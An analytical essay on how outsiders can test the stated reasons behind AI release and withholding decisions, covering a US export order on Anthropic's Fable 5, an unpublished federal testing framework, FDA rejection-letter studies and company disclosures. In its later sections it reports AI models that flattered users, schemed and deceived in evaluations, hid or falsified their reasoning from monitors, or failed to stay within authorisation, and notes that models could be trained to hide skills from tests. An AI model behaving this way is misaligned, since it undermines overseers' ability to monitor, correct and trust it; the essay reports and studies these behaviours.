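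The way the order ended is also ambiguous. DW reports that Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security problems proactively. The letter granting a partial restoration on 26 June had also included a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that it didn't explain the phrase. The government might have wanted these promises to prevent another bypass, but it would also have wanted them if it sought more control over Anthropic's releases, whether or not the first bypass was serious. Kessler later told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the government's preferred route to release.

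Some evidence suggested that the government had singled Anthropic out. According to Rozenshtein, it reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking skills, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. But Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that on 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners. If officials asked for that limit, they were also restricting Anthropic's main competitor. An informal agreement of this kind is even harder to test than the Fable order, because there is no order to challenge in court.

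### What a court could have reviewed

Export control law rules out most of the tests described above. Challengers normally bring claims like those in *State Farm* and the census case under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside arbitrary decisions. According to a Lawfare article on chip exports, the Export Control Reform Act exempts export control decisions from review under that law, though courts can still consider whether Commerce has exceeded its statutory powers. Courts can generally still hear constitutional claims as well.

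A claim that the Commerce Department exceeded its powers is hard to win. FedEx brought one against the export rules and lost in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. *FedEx Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce et al* (2020) describes the broad authority Congress had given the Secretary to restrict exports and transfers. An appeals court agreed with the ruling in 2022, holding that a challenger must show a clear violation of a specific command in the statute.

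Legion LegalTech, a startup that had built its product on Fable 5, sued on 23 June. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) lists Legion's claims that the order exceeded two export and emergency powers statutes and violated the Administrative Procedure Act. The last claim had to overcome the exclusion. On the others, a judge could have ruled on whether access to a model is an export, but without considering whether the bypass was dangerous. Commerce withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, which removed most of what Legion wanted a court to undo.

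So it would have been much easier for a court to review whether Lutnick had the power to issue the order than whether his reason was true. Someone alleging that he issued it to punish Anthropic for its speech would have had a better chance of getting evidence of his motive. Anthropic was the obvious party to bring that claim, but it spent those weeks negotiating, and a company that needs its product back in days has good reason not to wait for documents.

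### The blacklisting of Anthropic

Anthropic had brought such a claim in an earlier dispute. It had refused to let the Department of War, as the government now calls the Defense Department, use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the department labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which cut it off from military work, and President Trump told other agencies to stop using its products. The stated reason was national security, in particular the danger that a supplier could interfere with systems the military relied on.

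Anthropic sued in March. In its complaint, reposted by the blog Clean Up City of St. Augustine (2026), the company described Claude as reportedly the department's most widely used frontier model and the only one on its classified systems. That counts somewhat against the stated reason, since it would be odd for a department that feared sabotage to rely so heavily on the product. But the department could have changed its mind after the company tried to limit how the department used the model.

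Later that month Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked the measures. She first considered whether distrust of Claude justified them, and reasoned that the department could stop using Claude without branding the company a danger to everyone else's supply chain. She then looked at the department's own records, which cited Anthropic's hostility in the press, and concluded that the government had probably punished the company for criticising it in public. Such retaliation violates the First Amendment even if the government also had a real security concern, unless it can show that it would have taken the same measures without the retaliatory motive. This test is close to asking whether security was a decisive reason.

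The ruling was preliminary. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under a different statute while it considered Anthropic's challenge. Rozenshtein wrote in mid-June that the company was still fighting the blacklisting in court. In September, TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale, test segreti di Trump in tribunale* still cited a judge's finding that the blacklisting was unlawful but mentioned no final judgment. It is unclear whether either case has since ended.

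The judge could test the stated reason because Anthropic had a constitutional claim and the government had to defend its measures with records. With the Fable order, Commerce never had to show a judge anything about the bypass.

### The unpublished testing framework

The government also has a general procedure for reviewing models before release, but hasn't published it. On 2 June 2026 President Trump gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process and a voluntary framework. The process would measure models' hacking skills and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, developers could give the government up to 30 days' access before release and help choose "trusted partners" for early access. A summary by the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) stresses that the order creates no mandatory licensing. Kessler's remark about the tools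 at his disposal suggests that developers who refuse might still face consequences.

The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was complete and met with selected companies the next day to discuss it. People briefed on the meeting told Axios that the framework applied to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks (*Scoop*, 2026). It excluded open models and didn't clearly define "state-of-the-art".

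Protect Democracy requested the framework and related records on 7 August and sued four agencies on 1 September. It didn't ask for the classified tests or thresholds. More than two dozen organisations from the left and right also urged publication in a letter reported by Semafor. On 15 September Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework's text, the terms for companies joining GOLD EAGLE (a related clearinghouse for software flaws), the identities of the trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programmes.

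The government answered on 30 October by withholding everything it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* confirms the refusal and reports that it came despite a September agreement between the two sides. The details come from Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), an article on a little-known website. It summarises the government's letter and its index of the 30 records, which total 60 pages. Such an index describes each withheld document and the grounds for withholding it, so that a requester can dispute the grounds without seeing the text.

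| Records | Pages | Exemptions claimed | What could count against the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | 1 (classified), 3 (another statute) and 5 (privileged) | Nobody had classified it, or it was already final policy |
| A draft executive order, dated 24 May | 7 | 5 | The government later adopted its legal reasoning as an official position |
| 28 emails and letters naming trusted partners to AI companies | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 (confidential business information) | The partners' names were already public, or the recipients had no security clearance |

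The index lists no terms for joining GOLD EAGLE. The only record the government cited on legal authority is the draft order, which reportedly includes discussion of the question with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The deliberative process privilege normally protects early drafts like this one, so the privilege claim looks strong. But the public still doesn't know what legal authority the government thinks it has, and the government could state that in a sentence without releasing the draft.

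### Was the framework classified?

Exemption 1 covers only properly classified information, and earlier reports had described the framework as unclassified. They relied on the June order, which labelled the measuring process as classified but not the framework, and on an official's reply when Axios asked about the secrecy. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports the official as saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The remark strongly implies that the framework was unclassified, but it is not a formal record of its status.

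The official may have been wrong, or may have overlooked a few classified passages, such as the threshold. Overlooking a few passages would justify removing them, but the government claims that it can't release any part of the seven pages. Officials may also have classified the document later. The executive order on classified information permits this even after someone has requested a document, if it has never been public and a senior official takes part in the decision. The order also allows officials to classify a collection of facts that are harmless separately but would reveal something damaging together. Or the government may be claiming too much secrecy.

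Knowing when officials classified the document, who did so and at what level would help to separate these explanations. According to Bot Mutiny, the government warned in its letter of "grave damage to national security". The classification rules use "damage", "serious damage" and "exceptionally grave damage" for their three levels, so the letter's wording doesn't show which level applies.

Officials may send classified information only to people with clearances, over approved systems. If recipients of the 28 records emailed to AI companies lacked clearances, either the information in the records was not classified then or officials mishandled it. A judge could find out what happened without publishing any partner's name.

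The Exemption 5 claim also faces a difficulty, because the White House called the framework complete, and under *Sears* an agency can't use the deliberative process privilege to hide its final policy. The government could answer that the framework was still a proposal, and Forlini (2026) reported that companies reviewed the "current draft" on 4 August. The government also invokes the separate presidential communications privilege, which can cover final documents. But in 2013 a federal judge rejected that privilege for an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid that the government had distributed widely among agencies. Showing the framework to private companies is arguably a wider disclosure than that, though these companies may have promised to keep it secret.

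The government has a stronger case for using Exemption 4 to withhold the partners' names, which it derived from AI companies' confidential customer lists. A company may not want competitors to know who its best customers are, and attackers might target firms with early access to a powerful model. The government could still publish its criteria for choosing partners and the number it approved. Without that information, nobody can check whether it chose firms because they protect hospitals and power stations or because they have connections in the White House.

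Courts usually defer to officials on classification, but they still examine the grounds. The Department of Justice (2025) summarises a case about intelligence records in which the judge asked whether disclosure would improperly reveal intelligence activities, sources or methods. A judge can also read the disputed pages privately. Bot Mutiny found no ruling on the framework by 6 November.

The White House has argued that parts of the evaluation must stay secret, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI safety framework*. Secrecy is reasonable for the test questions, because a developer who knew them could train a model to hide its skills. That risk is a weaker reason to share the procedure only with the companies whose models the government will test.

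Withholding the framework does more damage in one respect than withholding advice, because it hides the decision rule. If the government restricts one company's model under the framework and clears a competitor's, outsiders can't tell whether it applied the same rule to both.

### The testing centre's silence

Published test results could partly make up for a secret rule, but the government seems to have stopped their publication. In a letter of 26 June, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that officials had directed CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. CAISI had published an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro as recently as 1 May. Budd asked the White House to let CAISI continue publishing "to the extent possible", and argued that through this work it helped other researchers and warned American businesses about unsafe Chinese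 models.

Budd's letter cites no official reason for the halt but links its timing to the June order. That order put the Treasury and two security agencies in charge of the classified testing process, and let the director of one of them, the National Security Agency, decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. Security would be a poor reason to withhold every score, since CAISI had been publishing comparisons for months.

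The halt also affects the Fable 5 dispute. A few weeks after officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing, Kessler pointed Congress to CAISI for the government's analysis of frontier models. An outsider who accepted his answer would have nowhere to look for the evidence.

### How Britain handles the same problem

British law protects policy advice too, but officials must usually weigh the public interest before withholding it. Section 35 of the Freedom of Information Act 2000 covers the making of government policy, and section 36 covers free and frank advice. Under either section, a department can withhold information only if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure. Once ministers have made a decision, section 35 no longer protects the statistics behind it. Under Exemption 5 of the American law, agencies must consider whether disclosure would foreseeably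 harm an interest the exemption protects, but they don't have to weigh that harm against the public benefit.

A British freedom of information request for the reasons behind an AI restriction could fail. The general national security exemption requires weighing the public interest in disclosure against the public interest in secrecy, but information supplied by the intelligence agencies is absolutely exempt. Requesters can appeal to an independent commissioner and then to a tribunal, but the appeals may take longer than the model stays on the market.

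The UK AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, is part of a government department, so the act applies to it. It also publishes some results voluntarily. In May 2024 it reported tests of five models without naming them. Later that year, it and its American counterpart published joint evaluations of named models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Like METR, it depends on companies for early access, and it doesn't certify models as safe or decide whether companies may release them.

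Anthropic named the institute among those that had tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch. The institute therefore probably had evidence about how well those safeguards worked, which Anthropic and the US government disputed in June. A short public summary of how long its testers tried to get past the safeguards, and how far they got, would have given outsiders a third account from a body that had neither built the model nor ordered its removal.

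## When the confidential advice later became known

When the internal record becomes public, outsiders can compare it with what the decision-maker said at the time. Only a handful of AI cases allow this so far. The one systematic comparison comes from drug regulation, where government researchers could read both the confidential letters and the companies' announcements.

### Rejection letters and press releases

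When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declines to approve a drug, it sends the company a complete response letter listing the problems. Until 2025 the FDA normally kept these letters confidential unless it later approved the drug, though companies could publish the ones they received. Clinical Research News' *The Confidential Reasons Drugs Are Rejected by the FDA* (2015) contrasts this with the European Medicines Agency, which must publish its reasons.

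In 2015 Peter Lurie and colleagues at the FDA published a study in the medical journal BMJ that compared 61 letters, sent between August 2008 and June 2013, with the companies' press releases. They split each letter into statements, sorted the statements into seven subjects and 64 narrower ones, and checked whether the press release contained a match for each statement. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, a letter that called a drug unsafe, ineffective and badly manufactured would contain three statements.

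Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters*, did the same for letters that tell a company its application is too incomplete to review. Two researchers coded all the documents independently and agreed 91% of the time. They counted even a partial mention of a reason as disclosure, so their figures may overstate how much the companies disclosed.

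| | Complete response letters, 2008–13 | Refuse-to-file letters, 2008–17 |
|---|---|---|
| Letters studied | 61 | 103 |
| Company announced nothing | 11 (18%) | 87 (84%) |
| Company made an announcement that gave none of the FDA's reasons | 13 (21%) | 5 (5%) |
| Company gave at least one of the FDA's reasons | 37 (61%) | 11 (11%) |
| Share of the FDA's statements or reasons that companies disclosed | 93 of 687 (14%) | 35 of 644 (5%) |
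| The same share for safety and efficacy only | 52 of 341 (15%) | 11 of 196 (6%) |

The last two rows give shares of what the FDA wrote, not of what the companies wrote, so a press release could be entirely accurate and still disclose only 14% of the letter. This seems to be roughly what happened, since Lurie described the press releases as "typically accurate" but incomplete, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2015).

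Length explains part of the gap. The letters averaged 11 statements each, and few press releases have room for 11 technical objections. But companies also left out things that would have fitted in a sentence. Seven letters reported a higher death rate among patients who took the drug, and only one press release mentioned it. Of the 32 letters that called for a new clinical trial, 13 had no matching statement in a press release. *The many problems of the research enterprise* (Doshi, 2015) points out that no company published its letter.

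It would have been hard to guess which companies were leaving out the most. In figures reproduced by Pink Sheet (2015), companies gave at least one of the FDA's reasons for 70% of drugs that were the first of their kind and 56% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Ownership mattered more in the later study. Companies listed on US stock exchanges disclosed 14 of their 42 refuse-to-file letters, whereas private companies disclosed one of 35, in a filing by a company preparing to sell shares to the public. This gap is consistent with securities law making companies more forthcoming, but listed companies also have more investors asking questions.

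### The FDA starts publishing the letters

In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 complete response letters about drugs it had since approved. It cited the 2015 study and claimed that companies "often misrepresent" the agency's reasons. But the study mostly measured omission, so the claim went further than the evidence. The FDA also isn't a neutral judge of these disputes. A mismatch between a company's account and the FDA's letter means that the company described the FDA's view incompletely, and that view can be wrong. Fierce Biotech reports that Capricor, a drug developer, disputes the agency's reading of its data.

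In September 2025 the FDA promised to release new letters promptly and published 89 more about applications that were pending or withdrawn. According to *FDA’s Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters (“CRLs”)* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Debevoise, outsiders could now check a company's statements against the FDA's much sooner, which might increase the company's risk of being sued by investors.

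The policy soon drew objections. BioSpace's *FDA’s radical transparency policy for rejections runs into legal uncertainty* quotes a former FDA chief of staff, Elizabeth Jungman, as saying that publishing some of the letters is "just not legal", because the agency's rules treat even the existence of an application as confidential. In April 2026 an unnamed drug company petitioned the FDA to stop, complaining that one published letter had shown competitors how to win approval. It also wanted companies to have ten days to object before each release. The FDA paused publication that month but confirmed the pause only in July. It then posted 14 more letters and said it would continue. By 12 November it seemed to have stopped again, according to Liu (2026), in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*. The agency had planned to propose a formal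 rule in October. Until such a rule exists, officials can take this check away from outsiders at any time, perhaps without announcing it.

### What carries over to AI

The method carries over well to AI release decisions. A reviewer with access to both documents could split an internal recommendation into statements and count how many reached the public. The pattern of accurate but incomplete public statements probably carries over too, since AI companies also choose which parts of an awkward document to mention.

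The 14% figure doesn't carry over to AI releases. The drug companies were describing an FDA decision that hurt them, but an AI company that withholds a model is describing its own decision and may be happy for the danger to sound serious. A long system card could disclose most of the test results while leaving out the recommendation. An FDA letter is an official statement of the agency's reasons, whereas the advice on an AI model might be spread over a memo, a chat thread and a remark in a meeting.

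### Two disclosures by the companies themselves

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In its first explanation, dated 29 April and copied in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback from users.

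Three days later, OpenAI gave a fuller account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The automated tests before launch had generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. But some expert testers had felt that the model was "slightly off". They had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no test for it in its launch process. The company considered whether to hold the update back on the testers' impressions alone, but launched it because users had responded well, a decision it now called "the wrong call".

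This disclosure is unusually complete for a voluntary one, because it includes the evidence, the doubts and the deciding reason. It didn't contradict an earlier safety reason because OpenAI had given almost none. OpenAI admitted that it hadn't announced the update proactively or put enough information in the release notes. If it had announced in April that its evaluations looked good, the statement would have been true but would have left out the most useful warning.

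OpenAI did not publish how many testers had doubts, what they wrote, or whether any of them recommended against the launch. The warning is also hard to judge without knowing how often testers have doubts about updates that turn out fine. If they doubt every second update, ignoring them in April was a more reasonable mistake than it looks in hindsight. OpenAI promised to let such doubts block future launches even when the numbers look good, but only someone who sees the testers' comments could check whether it does.

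Anthropic disclosed stronger advice on the day it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The model's system card reported that Apollo Research, an external evaluator that studies deception by AI models, had tested an early version and advised against deploying it inside or outside the company. Apollo had found that this version schemed and deceived at high rates when deception helped it reach a goal. Anthropic thought the behaviour was largely due to a training problem that it had since mostly fixed, and it released a later version.

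Apollo's advice concerned a different version of the model, so it doesn't contradict Anthropic's case for release. But it makes that case depend on whether the fix worked, and Anthropic relied on its own testing to establish that. A second recommendation from Apollo, on the final version, would have been better evidence. Anthropic could also publish this advice fairly comfortably because it could report the fix in the same document. This example doesn't show whether Anthropic would publish an objection to the version it was about to sell.

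### GPT-4 Turbo and adult mode

The record about GPT-4 Turbo became public because of a conflict among OpenAI's leaders. In November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, stating publicly, without examples, that he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned within days. In March 2025 Keach Hagey reported in The Wall Street Journal on documents that Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist, had given to board members before the dismissal. According to one document, Altman had told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that the legal department thought GPT-4 Turbo didn't need review by the safety board that OpenAI shared with Microsoft. Murati asked the company's top lawyer, who said he had not told Altman that.

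Sutskever later testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that most of the screenshots in his memo had come from Murati, and acknowledged that relying on secondhand knowledge was a weakness. His testimony confirms where most of the screenshots came from, but it isn't independent evidence of what Altman said.

The dispute bears on a procedural claim about whether the rules required a review and what the lawyer had advised. It doesn't establish that GPT-4 Turbo was unsafe, or even that the model skipped the review. Altman might have misunderstood the lawyer or misrepresented him. Even thorough tests of the model could not have revealed the disagreement to outsiders, so a leaked message can be more useful than a benchmark for checking procedural claims.

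Advisers' objections to ChatGPT's planned "adult mode", which would have let verified adults have erotic conversations, also leaked. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that members of OpenAI's outside council on well-being had opposed it at a meeting in January. They feared that users would become emotionally dependent and that minors would get access. OpenAI had publicly said that month that it was delaying the feature to concentrate on work that mattered to more users.

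If the objections helped cause the delay, OpenAI's explanation understated the role of safety, whereas critics usually suspect that such explanations overstate it. But the feature could also have been a low priority regardless of what the council thought. The leak revealed what the advisers said, but not whether it influenced management's decision.

### The November 2026 report

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November 2026, reported that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. The article relied on more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with the debates. They described models that were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote misleading versions of it for the people monitoring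 them. Some thought the problems could be fixed. Others wanted the companies to stop training new models, and some feared that executives would put profits first.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic replied that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and cited its training delay. Neither reply confirms or denies that anyone had advised against releasing a particular model. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* adds that the report includes no executive's response to the fear about profits.

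In August Anthropic had given a more routine reason for not releasing a model it called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release. Staff were meanwhile using Model 2 heavily for coding and other work. Both accounts can be true if the unnamed sources meant other models, but Mills doesn't identify any models. If they meant Model 2, Anthropic's August explanation may have left out the more important reason.

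Six days after the report, Anthropic gave inadequate misuse classifiers as its reason for postponing general releases. Such classifiers can block requests for malware, but they do little about a model that conceals its reasoning. The stated reason may therefore be incomplete, at least for the models that worried these employees. Anthropic separately limited internal use of one model, and the reason it gave, monitoring and controls, is closer to their concern. OpenAI's reason for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, that the model didn't reliably stay within its authorisation, is also closer.

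The concern is unlikely to have been invented, since there were more than two dozen sources and employees risk their jobs by talking to reporters. But some sources were outside the two companies, and readers can't tell how many worked at each, how many had seen the tests themselves, or how many supported each claim. Those inside could be most of a small containment team or a tiny fraction of the workforce. Colleagues who are satisfied with the safeguards have little reason to call a journalist. And if twenty people heard about the same alarming test, their accounts still describe only one observation of the model.

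A named source is easier to weigh because others can ask how the source knows, and colleagues can contradict the claim. In September, Fortune (2026) quoted an Anthropic insider, Marks, as saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." His remark still isn't a survey, and general concern among senior staff isn't the same as a formal recommendation against a release.

### How the routes compare

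| Route | Examples | Delay | What comes out | Which cases it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary disclosure | Claude Opus 4, GPT-4o | None to about a week | A summary in the company's own words | Problems that the company has fixed or everyone has noticed |
| Litigation | GPT-4 Turbo, the US census question | Months to years | Original documents and sworn testimony, but only on disputed points | Decisions that made somebody angry enough to sue |
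| Leaks | Adult mode, the November 2026 report | Weeks or months, sometimes before the final decision | Fragments, often without the documents | Decisions that alarmed staff or advisers |
| Delayed publication | FDA letters, Federal Reserve transcripts | Often several years | Most of the record, with redactions | All decisions, unless publication depends on the outcome |

The refuse-to-file letters allow a direct comparison of the first and last routes. Companies that disclosed a letter did so after a median of five days, but companies overall revealed only 5% of the FDA's reasons. The FDA published redacted letters after a median of 34 months, and only for drugs it had approved, so the published letters mostly described problems the companies had already solved. Chahal and colleagues found that 66 of the 103 letters were still undisclosed in July 2019.

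A 34-month delay would outlast most AI models. Publication after a fixed period would be the least biased of the four routes, although it may make advisers more guarded, as it did at the Federal Reserve. Lawsuits for government records are less dependable, and the one over the US testing framework had produced only an index by early November.

The routes can also work together. Murati's screenshots went into a memo for the board, a journalist described the memo, and lawyers then questioned its author under oath. Each step made the next easier, because a lawyer can demand a document more effectively once somebody has revealed that it exists.

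### Why these cases can't give a rate

The cases above are weak evidence that companies usually leave something important out. A case becomes public because somebody sued, leaked or confessed, and people are probably more likely to do that when the public account was wrong.

Suppose companies have made 200 release decisions, and the internal record has come out for 15 of them. In 6 of the 15, it contradicts the stated reason. The rate among known cases is 40%, but the overall rate could be very different:

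| | Misstated reasons | Share that come out | Accurate reasons | Share that come out | Known cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If 10% of reasons are misstated | 20 | 30% | 180 | 5% | 6 misstated, 9 accurate |
| If 40% of reasons are misstated | 80 | 7.5% | 120 | 7.5% | 6 misstated, 9 accurate |

An outsider would see the same 15 cases either way. The bias could run in the other direction, because a company with a damaging file has a strong reason to settle a lawsuit before anyone reads the file. Finding more cases by the same routes wouldn't solve the problem.

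Lurie's team avoided this problem by starting from a complete list of letters, including those that companies never mentioned. A similar study of AI would start with every major release decision at several companies over a fixed period, including decisions to withhold a model that the public never heard about. A reviewer with access to the files would take all of them or a random sample. Two people would independently compare each stated reason with the internal recommendation. They would record omissions separately from contradictions, so that a company that left out a minor doubt would not count the same as one that reversed its advisers' conclusion. The reviewer could publish only the totals, as the FDA's researchers did, without identifying any company or adviser.

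Such a sample would need to be fairly large. If the reviewer found contradictions in 6 of 60 randomly chosen decisions, the true rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 20%. If the reviewer found none in 30, it could still be as high as about 10%. One company makes too few major release decisions in a year for a sample that large, so several competitors would have to give the same reviewer access to their files.
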